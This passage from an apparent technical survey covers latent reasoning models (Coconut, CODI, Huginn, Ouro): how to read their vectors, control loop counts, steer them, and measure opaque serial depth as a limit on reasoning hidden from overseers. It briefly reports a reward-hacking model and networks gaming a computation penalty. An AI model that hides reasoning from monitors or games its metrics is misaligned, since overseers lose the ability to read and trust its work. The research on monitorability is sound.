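All these lenses depend on hidden states having some stable relation to words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models develop this relation because words are their only output and most of their input. Both reasons are weaker for Coconut and CODI, whose latent steps take vectors as input and produce vectors as output. But these vectors still pass through layers trained on text, and the model eventually has to answer in words.

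The feedback could even make the J-lens more useful than vocabulary projection. In an ordinary model, the top-layer state affects only the choice of the next word, so the two methods give the same reading at that layer. In Coconut, that state also becomes the next input, so a lens fitted through this connection could show which words a latent vector makes more likely several steps later. Researchers would probably need a separate lens for each latent step, given how short the range was in looped models.

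There is good evidence that training a model to write about something changes its internal processing. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give an ethical reflection when someone interrupted a task and asked for one, then tested it without interruptions. On tasks where an earlier turn contained a fabricated software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the lens output. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

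Written solutions may affect latent vectors in a similar way. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* says that aligning CODI with a model that writes its steps encourages CODI's latent reasoning to inherit the structure of those steps. Liang and Pan removed parts of CODI's training, and their results suggest that practice in writing the steps matters more than the alignment.

Models can sometimes form readable states without written steps. Huginn learned from ordinary text, with no loss applied to its individual loops, and Wang and Reid still found concepts in it that they could read and edit. Gurnee and colleagues examined a reward-hacking model and found that words such as "fake" and "secretly" became more frequent in its J-space during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Training on outcomes evidently doesn't have to erase the connection between a model's internal states and words.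 But both models kept producing text throughout, which continued to favor keeping that connection.

The looped models of Sesodia and colleagues, which come closer to training on answers alone, suggest a mixed outcome. Probes read their intermediate steps much more reliably than vocabulary projection did, so the steps were there, but mostly in a form the output layer couldn't read. A J-lens might recover some of them by correcting for the change in form. If it failed, a sparse autoencoder could still find their directions, because it doesn't assume they are connected to words, but someone would then have to work out what the directions mean.

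To test this directly, researchers could train the same latent reasoner twice, once with written solutions and once with answers only, on a task where both reach similar accuracy. They could then compare how well probes, the J-lens and an autoencoder recover the intermediate results, and whether swapping those results changes the answer. If the probes worked equally well on both models but the J-lens worked only on the first, training on answers alone would have moved the reasoning away from words but left it readable. If all three methods failed on the second model, it might store its steps in a more complicated form or solve the problems using different steps.

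## Making a model think longer, or differently, without words

Finding a concept in a latent vector doesn't give anyone control over it. Suppose an engineer decodes a model's vectors and discovers that the model often leaves out the bonuses in problems like the one about the 600 employees. She wants it to spend longer on such problems or handle the percentages more carefully. If the model reasoned in text, she could try both without looking inside it.

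### What people can do with written reasoning

The simplest way to change how a model reasons is to ask in the prompt, for example with "Check each percentage before you add anything". Most current models have learned to follow such requests. An engineer can also set a token budget, and the software running the model forces an answer when the budget runs out. To lengthen the reasoning, the software can replace the model's end-of-thinking marker with a word such as "Wait". The model then continues from that word and often rechecks its work. The engineer can also correct a step herself. If the model writes that 10% of 600 is 50, she can change the 50 to 60 and let the model continue from there.

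| Method | What it acts on | What a latent reasoner offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for more care | The prompt | The same prompt, but no readable steps that show whether it helped |
| Token budget | The number of words before the answer | A number of vectors or loops, often the one used in training |
| Appending a word | The input to the next step | A vector, but nobody knows which one means "wait" |
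| Correcting a step | A line that later steps reread | A vector that someone has to decode first |

Even asking a model to think longer or differently may not work on the small research models, because many of them start from GPT-2, which was not trained to follow instructions, and are then trained only on arithmetic or logic problems.

Commercial models often reduce these controls to an effort setting. For GPT-6 Astra, Raschka mentions Medium, High, Extra High and Max. He skipped the top two in a drawing test to save tokens, so higher settings presumably produce more tokens. Users can't tell from a setting's name whether it also changes the computation behind each token.

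### Changing the number of latent vectors

Coconut and CODI use six latent vectors on arithmetic because their developers trained them with six. Training with more doesn't guarantee more reasoning. When Liang and Pan gave CODI up to 20 vectors, its chain of intermediate results didn't get longer. Zhao and colleagues trained SELR with two, four, six or eight vectors, and six gave the best accuracy on most of their test sets.

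Ideally, the number of latent vectors would depend on the problem. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of SELR with a variable number, but they found it hard to teach the model to produce the marker that ends latent reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at a fixed budget instead, and reported the best accuracy from any budget they tried. Nobody could choose the budget this way in practice, because it requires checking the answers first. Even with this advantage, the variable-length version generally did worse than the fixed one.

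*Latent Thought Flow* (2026) points out that latent steps are unobserved, so the training data has no labels showing which steps were informative or how many a problem needed. The paper's model draws latent vectors from a learned probability distribution until it decodes an end marker. It can also draw none and answer immediately.

Known solutions can supply the missing labels. The model in *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) turns questions into formal database queries, and each training question comes with a trace of $T$ steps. A small classifier $r$ reads every latent state $h_t$ and learns to predict whether to continue or stop:

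$$L_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \text{CE}\big(r(h_t),\, y_t\big), \qquad y_t = \begin{cases} \text{continue} & t \le T \\ \text{stop} & t = T+1 \end{cases}$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The classifier learns the length of the reference solution, which may differ from the number of steps this model needs.

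*Learning When to Stop* (2025) adds a similar stop-or-continue classifier to a model with six latent vectors, but trains the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding accuracy and penalizing length. Reasoning length fell by 52.94% with no loss of accuracy. If the model originally used six vectors for every question, it used about 2.8 on average after training. This saving is useful, but it also means that more than half of the original latent steps were unnecessary, which fits the early-stopping results.

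CoLaR, the model in *Think Silently, Think Fast* (2025), lets the user set a compression factor, which is the number of written tokens each latent step replaces. A lower factor produces longer reasoning. CoLaR worked poorly with factors that weren't whole numbers, such as 1.5, and with factors above the highest one in its training. Its accuracy roughly matched written reasoning and surpassed it on only one benchmark, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA.

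More vectors don't always mean more sequential steps either. The model in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* refines a whole block of latent vectors in parallel, so a wider block can hold more information but gets no more passes. When the block size varied between 8, 12 and 16 vectors depending on the length of the written solution, the best model scored 60.1%, the same as with a fixed eight. This isn't surprising, since eight vectors were already enough to reconstruct 98.7% of the written solutions exactly. Variable widths should help on data with a wider range of solution lengths, according to the paper.

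### Changing the number of loops

It is easier to change how much computation a looped model does, because the number of loops can be set at run time. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with random loop counts for this purpose. The table combines their results with those of *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, which made Huginn answer grade-school arithmetic questions without writing steps. SciQ tests scientific facts, and ARC-Easy contains grade-school science questions.

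| Loops | SciQ | ARC-Easy | MMLU | GSM8k, no written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 23.6% | – |
| 4 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 23.3% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 31.4% | 4.9% |
| 64 | – | – | – | 4.7% |
| 256 | – | – | – | 4.6% |

The early loops help a lot on SciQ and ARC-Easy, and the later ones add little. On GSM8k, going from 32 loops to 256 takes about eight times as much computation in the looped layers and does not improve performance.

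Comparisons between 16 and 32 loops need some caution. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Geiping and colleagues report scores of 48.7% at 16 loops and 65.2% at 32, but they write that the model comes close to its peak score with only eight loops. Their table may mix two scoring methods.

Loops make a much larger difference when Huginn also writes out its steps. Its accuracy on GSM8k then rose from 0% with one loop to 34.8% with 32. On the harder ARC-Challenge questions, the number of useful loops depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one, and 32 with 25 to 50. Extra loops seem to help most when the model has written steps or examples to work from.

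In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Ouro with at most four loops and tested it with up to eight. The Thinking versions in the table also write out their reasoning. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level science problems, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Loops | OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking | AIME 2024, 2.6B Thinking | MMLU, 2.6B base |
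|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 51.6% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 68.6% | 52.0% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 70.7% | 75.6% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 76.4% | 64.7% | 74.6% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 74.4% |
| 6 | 69.5% | 69.2% | 56.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 | 69.0% | 57.6% | 49.7% | 72.9% |
| 8 | 66.8% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 72.2% |

Doubling the larger model's loops from four to eight cuts its OlympiadBench score almost in half but lowers its MMLU score by only 2.4 points. One plausible reason is that small errors can build up over the thousands of predictions in an olympiad solution, while a multiple-choice question takes only one.

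The loop count affects safety as well as accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro gave fewer harmful responses with more loops, even beyond four, where its test scores fell.

### Learning when to stop

A fixed loop count gives every word the same amount of computation. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a rule that lets a network choose. After each step $n$, a small halting unit reads the state $s^n$ and produces a value between 0 and 1. The network stops at step $N$, when the sum of these values reaches $1 - \epsilon$:

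$$h^n = \sigma(W s^n + b), \qquad N = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} h^i \ge 1 - \epsilon\Big\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} h^i$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The remainder $R$ is whatever the earlier steps left over. Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight in the output |
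|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 4, so $N = 4$ and $R = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The output is a weighted average over all four steps. If the right answer has probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 at those steps, its probability in the output is $0.02 + 0.08 + 0.21 + 0.36 = 0.67$.

Without a penalty, a network would keep computing for as long as possible to avoid mistakes. Graves therefore adds a cost to the loss:

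$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \tau\,(N + R)$$

In the example, the cost is $4 + 0.4 = 4.4$. If training raised the third halting value from 0.3 to 0.7, the network would stop at step 3 with a remainder of 0.7, and the cost would fall to 3.7.

The developer has to set the penalty on computation, $\tau$, by hand, and Graves found that the networks were quite sensitive to it. One of his tasks was to decide whether a list of up to 64 binary values contained an odd number of ones. A small network got almost 40% of the lists wrong without the halting rule, but the average error fell below 5% with the rule as long as $\tau$ was 0.03 or less. At low values of $\tau$, networks with the same training setup found correct solutions that took widely different numbers of steps, so $\tau$ influences the amount of computation but doesn't determine it.

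Ouro has a similar gate. After loop $t$, it gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, provided the model hasn't stopped already. The model exits at the first loop where the total probability of having stopped reaches a threshold $q$:

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{t} (1 - \lambda_j) \ge q$$

If the first three values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.7 stops it after three. The user can set the threshold $q$ without retraining, but can't get more than four loops this way.

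Zhu and colleagues had to keep the gate from always choosing the last loop. Later loops predict better, so they attract more of the exit probability, which gives them more of the training signal and makes them better still. A term in the loss that rewards spreading the probability over all loops counteracts this. They then froze the model and trained the gate alone to continue when another loop would help. If $I$ is the reduction in loss from that loop, the target probability of continuing is

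$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

They describe a target near 0 as a recommendation to exit, but they set $I$ to zero when a loop makes the prediction worse, so with these constants the target never falls below $\sigma(-0.25) = 0.44$. Even a perfectly trained gate would give a useless loop only a 56% chance of being the exit. The rule also accounts for improvement only one loop ahead, so it undervalues a loop whose benefit appears later.

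The gate still works fairly well. With the extra gate training, Ouro scored 66% on MMLU at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% without it. A rule that stops looping once the hidden state barely changes scored within one or two points of the trained gate.

### Simple rules do about as well

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested whether a model needs a learned gate. They trained small models with up to six loops on arithmetic modulo 23, using problems of up to ten operations. Some models learned a gate during training. Others had no gate and learned to answer after every loop, with a fixed weight for each loop's loss. Popescu and colleagues stopped these models as soon as the best answer's score was far enough ahead of the second best. The table shows the average number of loops each kind needed to reach a given accuracy.

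| Training | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% accuracy | Loops for 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no gate | Gap between the top two scores | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| One-layer gate | The gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Two-layer gate | The gate | 3.58 | Not reached |

The gates did worse because, during training, they determine where to stop and their probabilities also weight each loop's loss. If a gate gives the second loop a probability of 0.1, that loop's loss gets a weight of only 0.1, so its answers may stay poor.

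Popescu and colleagues checked this by freezing trained models and fitting new gates to them. A new gate worked well on a model trained with fixed weights but did not improve a model trained with a gate. The gate could therefore represent a good stopping rule, and the problem was in the states that the model trained with a gate had learned to produce.

On Ouro, the existing gate was compared with the best simple rule for each combination of six tests and two model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in 5 of the 12 comparisons, used fewer loops in 7, and did both in 3. Many of the differences were tiny, so neither method is clearly better.

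Stopping early saves time. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the gate cut Ouro-1.4B's average from 4 loops to 2.8 and made it 1.43 times as fast, while accuracy fell from 43.0% to 42.0%. But these methods only remove loops that a model doesn't need, and none of them can make it think harder than it did in training.

### Why more steps need not mean more thought

Appending "Wait" to a written chain changes the model's input, whereas another loop gives the same block the same text again. Huginn updates its state by $s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$, where $e$ is the processed text. Suppose the state reaches a point $s^*$ with

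$$s^* = R(e, s^*)$$

Every further loop then returns $s^*$. If the model's answer to the employee problem is 420 at that point, it will still be 420 after 1,000 loops. Real states only come close to a fixed point, but if most of them had settled near one, we would expect GSM8k scores to stay flat beyond 32 loops, as they do.

Geiping and colleagues use this settling as a stopping rule, ending the loops for a word when the predicted probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, this lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56. Huginn took 3.5 more loops on average to settle for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. The difference may reflect how predictable the words of a mathematical answer are. A model can also settle quickly on a wrong answer.

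A model's confidence can also mislead. When Olszowiec and colleagues added strong noise to the hidden states of looped models, the Ouro models were more certain of their next word at every loop than without it, and they settled on a word earlier. A rule that stops when the model is confident would have ended the damaged computation sooner than the undamaged one.

Training can also break the link between a measured amount of computation and the real one. Graves first tried penalizing the expected stopping time, and the networks found a way around it. They set the first halting value just below the threshold and kept the next ones at zero until they were ready to stop. For example, a network could put a probability of 0.98 on step 1 and 0.02 on step 10. Its expected stopping time would be

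$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$$

although it runs all ten steps. The networks then made the numbers in the last step very large, so that it dominated the output despite its small weight. Anyone who relied on the expected stopping time would have thought that these networks hardly computed at all.

### Deriving a direction for the reasoning

Changing the amount of computation doesn't tell a model what to do with it. For that, researchers mostly use steering vectors. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the standard recipe. They collect two contrasting sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt in one layer, and subtract the averages:

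$$v = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} h(x), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value reverses its direction. If the average state is $(3, 1)$ for cheerful prompts and $(1, 1)$ for neutral ones, then $v = (2, 0)$, and steering with $\lambda = 0.5$ adds $(1, 0)$ to the state. The subtraction cancels everything the two sets have in common, but $v$ still mixes cheerfulness with whatever else differs between them, such as prompt length.

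Steering can control reasoning in models that think in text. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), changing a single feature at the first generated token made Qwen models reason step by step, even though the prompt contained a control token meant to prevent this. On questions that mainly required recalling facts, the steered model's output described step-by-step reasoning as unnecessary. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) cites a method called ReBalance, which adjusts the steering vector as the model reasons to prevent too much or too little thinking.

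*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found a direction that affects whether a model uses a particular written step. Adding this direction to the step's hidden states can force the model to use the step in its answer, and subtracting it can make the model ignore the step. For example, a chain might contain the wrong line "10% of 600 is 50". If subtracting the direction changes the answer from wrong to right, the model has stopped relying on that line.

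In all these cases, researchers can read the text that follows and see whether the reasoning changed as they intended.

### Steering latent vectors toward a happy persona

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried to steer latent vectors to make models' answers sound happy. They asked the four models from their swapping experiment, which had learned either to write up to five steps or to produce five latent vectors, for opinions on various topics.

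They derived the direction from a linear probe instead of from two averages. The probe's training data came from the same questions with and without an instruction to answer in "a very happy and cheerful tone". Such a probe computes $P(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, the probability that a state belongs to the unwanted class. Zhang, Tang and colleagues looked for the smallest change that lowers this probability to a target $P_0$. For a linear probe, this change points directly against $w$, and its length is

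$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ell(P(h)) - \ell(P_0)}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \ell(P) = \ln \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

For example, let $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. Lowering the probability from 0.88 to 0.12 means lowering $\ell$ from 2 to −2. The shortest push that does this has length $4/5 = 0.8$ and direction $(-0.6, -0.8)$.

They applied such changes to the written steps only, to the latent vectors only, or to everything the model generated. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer matched the happy persona.

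| Model | Written steps: before → after | Latent vectors: before → after | Everything: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 26% → 100% | 3% → 3.75% | 26.25% → 100% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 31.25% → 46.75% | 22% → 17.75% | 15.75% → 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% → 93.75% | 7.5% → 9.5% | 5.25% → 100% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 22% → 75.25% | 7.5% → 6.25% | 4.25% → 100% |

Steering the latent vectors had almost no effect, and in two models the share of happy answers fell slightly. The directions the probes found did work in every model when Zhang, Tang and colleagues also applied them to the words of the answer (last column), so useless directions do not explain the weak effect.

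The comparison is still less fair than it looks. Five written steps contain many more tokens than five latent vectors, so the researchers could intervene in many more places in the text condition. Changing the hidden states of a written step probably also changes its words, and a model that has just written five cheerful sentences is likely to continue in the same tone even if its reasoning has not changed more deeply.

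The latent mode also damaged some of the models. Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is unnatural, and found that LLaMA 3 8B scored 238 in latent mode, compared with 11 for the original model. A judge is unlikely to rate garbled text as happy, however someone changes the vectors. But garbled text can't explain the result for LLaMA 2 7B, which wrote as fluently in latent mode as the original model did (9.7 against 10.1) and whose answers still didn't become happier.

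As in the swapping experiment, the models were trained in latent reasoning only on logic puzzles, which wouldn't teach them to store a tone of voice in the vectors. The experiment shows that these vectors don't control these models' persona, but it provides little evidence on whether people could steer vectors that a model needs for its task.

### Why patching works where steering failed

The activation patching experiments on CODI did change answers through the latent vectors, for example by replacing 16 with 18 in the problem about the growing team. Unlike the persona test, they used arithmetic, where CODI depends on its vectors, and they changed a quantity that the vectors already carried. Patching also inserts a vector that the model produced on another problem, so the new input is more likely to resemble the model's normal input, whereas a steering vector can push a state into a region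 that never occurs in practice.

*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (Huang and Qi, 2026) offers another explanation. Steering latent vectors affected the later text much less than steering written steps, even when both moved the hidden states by comparable amounts. Huang and Qi could still identify the task from the latent vectors. The model's output distribution changed abruptly where latent reasoning ended and text began, so they suggest that the effects of steering get lost there. They call this a "latent-to-language transition gap".

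The patching results limit how general this gap can be, because CODI's six vectors also come before a switch to text, and changes to them still had an effect after it. Redundancy could produce the same pattern as a gap, since a model that can answer from the question alone may not use a steered vector even if the vector contains information about the task. Steering CODI's vectors on arithmetic would help distinguish the two explanations. If a computed direction from 16 to 18 worked as well as a patched vector, the boundary wouldn't be the obstacle, but if only the patched vector worked, the problem would be the computed direction.

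Patching has a serious practical limit. To put 60 into a vector, the engineer needs another problem in which the model has already computed 60 at the same position, so she can't use patching for a step that the model never takes.

### Turning a goal into a vector

Yu and colleagues call latent representations "machine-native". An intention like the engineer's, "check the percentages before adding them", is hard to express in that form.

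She could try to derive a steering vector by running CODI on 100 problems with this instruction and 100 without it, then subtracting one set's average vector from the other's. This works only if the model checks its percentages when instructed to. If it doesn't follow the instruction, the difference reflects only the extra words in the prompt. With a text model, she could read the chains of thought and keep only those that contain a check, but with CODI she would first need a way to recognize a check in the vectors.

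An optimizer can search for a steering vector directly. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) did this with GPT-2, adjusting the vector to maximize the probability of a chosen sentence. This method turns a sentence into a vector that makes the model output that sentence. Applied to the engineer's goal, it would find a vector that makes the model write "check the percentages", which the model could do without checking anything.

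Energy-based calibration tries to improve the latent vectors without naming a direction in advance. A separate network $E$ gives each vector $z$ a number, its energy, and learns to give low values to vectors from good reasoning. The method then moves each new vector a small distance downhill before the model uses it:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\, \nabla_z E(z)$$

Here $\nabla_z E$ is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. Taking these steps could make a model more accurate or consistent, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The examples used to train $E$ determine what counts as good, so the same $E$ pushes toward the same kind of reasoning whatever she asks for. To make the model check percentages, she would have to train $E$ on vectors she already knows contain such checks. If the training labels come from final answers, as with Huginn's classifier,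 low energy may mean only that the model is likely to be right.

A translator that works in both directions comes closer to what she needs. The reconstructor of a Natural Language Autoencoder turns an edited explanation back into a vector, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Claude's planned rhyme. The SIM-CoT and SELR decoders only turn vectors into text, so editing their output has no effect on the model. Even with a reconstructor, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" is a much simpler edit than adding a check, because it only swaps one concept in a plan the model already has.

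Thinking States avoids the translation problem by computing each state from a short written thought. A person could correct a thought before the model compresses it, as they would a line in a chain of thought. Writing the thoughts brings back some of the computation that reasoning without words avoids, and the method is less accurate on arithmetic than ordinary written steps.

The model's thoughts on arithmetic are equations because its training data contained equations. The compression block was never trained on a thought like "check the percentages", so it may not turn it into anything useful. The engineer could insert "0.1 × 600 = 60" instead, but then she would be doing that part of the problem herself.

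## Measuring how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows

A developer who can't read or edit a model's vectors can still choose an architecture that limits how much reasoning happens in them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes calculating that limit as opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of dependent computations that a model can run without passing through a state people can read.

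The measure matters for safety because a model with a low opaque depth has to write down intermediate results when a problem takes many dependent steps, and an overseer can read them. A capable model may solve the employee problem in one pass, but a plan with hundreds of steps that build on each other won't fit in one pass.

### Counting operations instead of layers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a network's depth by breaking it down into a circuit of simple operations. Each operation combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Operations that run in parallel count once, so adding eight numbers in pairs has depth three, while adding them one at a time has depth seven. Counting layers would be simpler, but there is no agreed definition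 of a layer, and it is unclear whether a normalisation step counts as one.

Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, and the definition uses the shallowest one:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \ \max_{P \text{ in } C} \ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths in a circuit. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge lookup table of every possible input and its output would give any model a low depth.

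Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the network as its developers built it. They mark some states as readable, such as the words that go in and come out. Starting from each readable state, their algorithm traces back through everything that state depends on and stops at the previous readable states. If $d(v)$ is the depth of one operation $v$, the depth up to that point is

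$$D(v) = d(v) + \max_{u \to v} D(u), \qquad D(u) = 0 \text{ if } u \text{ is readable}$$

where $u \to v$ means that $v$ uses the result of $u$. The largest value that the algorithm finds is the bound.

A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of at most $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which adds 2 to the depth. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products in pairs over two rounds (2) and applies ReLU (1), which adds 4. The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of addition, which adds 3.

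Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and wrote a program that calculates them from a model's code. The table gives both figures at each model's maximum text length.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

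The hand-calculated depth is between 173 and 188 operations per layer, so the number of layers predicts depth well for ordinary models. Text length hardly matters. Doubling it adds only 8 operations to the 1B model, because attention can sum over positions in pairs. The program's figures are about 28% too high because it misses some shortcuts, but it takes seconds instead of hours.

The program is less reliable for comparing different designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many subnetworks. The program gave a depth of 4,096, and they concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones of similar size. This comparison is misleading because their example had 28 layers and a text length of 512 tokens, while the Gemma model they compared it with had 48 layers and 128,000 tokens. Among the newer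 Gemma 4 models, the program gives the mixture-of-experts model a greater depth than a larger ordinary one, but this is also misleading because the program counts a sorting operation that only makes the code run faster.

### A 12-layer model that feeds back six vectors

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. When it reasons as Coconut with six latent vectors, it needs 12 layers to produce the first vector and another 12 for each of the next five, which makes 72. It then runs the sixth vector through the stack once more to choose the first word of the answer:

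$$12 \times (6 + 1) = 84$$

If the model wrote six words instead, it would also run 84 layers before answering, but a reader would see a new word after every 12. Its opaque depth would therefore be 12 layers, one seventh of Coconut's.

The example fits the definition. A readable marker stands between the sixth vector and the answer, but the answer can draw on the vectors directly through attention, so a path of 84 layers still bypasses the marker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a general bound for this design that is proportional to the number of layers times the number of latent steps. That product is 72 here, one pass short of the 84-layer path, but the bound leaves out constant factors, so the extra pass doesn't affect it.

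The result depends on treating the six vectors as unreadable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume this for their bound but consider the question open, because vocabulary projection might recover words from the vectors. If all six counted as readable, Coconut's opaque depth would drop back to 12 layers.

### Who decides what is readable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a model's state is readable. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. The other is to look at how the model was trained. A state is probably readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating human writing or pleasing human readers, and other training pressures were weak. Reinforcement learning on hard problems adds such a pressure, since it rewards a chain of thought for being useful. They think that the chains of current reasoning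 models are still readable, but that much more of this training could make them unreadable.

They also describe checking for hidden content by paraphrasing the intermediate text and seeing whether the model does worse. If it does, the model may have been relying on something other than the meaning of the words. Doing this with latent vectors would require a way to translate from vectors to text and back.

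Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an earlier version on its blog on September 10, 2026. Under their rule, a state is readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted":

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
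- It uses only the outputs the model had then, with no added vectors or invented symbols.
- Nobody has retrained the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data.

These conditions also imply that training must not send gradients back through the state, because the gradients would turn it into whatever is most useful to the next layer. Coconut fails both this condition and the second one.

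The two approaches disagree about several designs.

| Intermediate state | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning that training has made hard to read | May not be readable | Readable |
| Soft Thinking's averages of word embeddings | Readable | Not readable |
| Coconut's latent vectors | Open question | Not readable |

Sheffield and colleagues accept that their rule gives the wrong impression in the first case. In return, a company knows the depth in advance and can't lower it by arguing that its vectors are understandable. The third condition also prevents a company from passing off reasoning in vectors as reasoning in paragraphs of text by putting a Natural Language Autoencoder between passes. If the text reproduced the vectors almost perfectly, the model would still be reasoning in vectors.

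Sheffield and colleagues also count operations differently. One of their gates can perform any operation on two 32-bit values, which lets them merge several small steps into one, and a circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. Counting this way lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, so figures from the two definitions aren't comparable. They suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

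For a standard model with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text length of $S$, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. GPT-2 Small has $d = 768$ and $S = 1{,}024$, so one pass has a depth of about $12 \times 67 = 804$. With six latent vectors, the depth is seven times that, or 5,628. By this measure, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 can do nearly three times as much hidden serial work as Gemma 3 1B.

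No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per word. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth would increase by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A version of Coconut that reasoned for 1,000 steps would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

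Looped models fall in between. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, and depth increases in proportion to the number of loops. Normally, a layer can use only states from the same level or below at earlier positions, so every path leads upwards. In one much deeper variant, the first loop at a new word can also read what the last loop stored at the previous word. A path can then return to the bottom without passing through text, so the depth grows with every word the model writes.

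### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1 times

The choice of readable states made a large difference for DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's version of Gemma 4 that doesn't write from left to right. The model starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*). It then starts the next canvas with the finished text as context.

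Between steps, the model passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. The vector is a weighted average of word embeddings, much like an input in Soft Thinking. Engels and colleagues used the program by Brown-Cohen and colleagues to calculate the depth with and without counting these states as readable.

| Model | Bound on opaque depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
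| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make its depth about a third as large.

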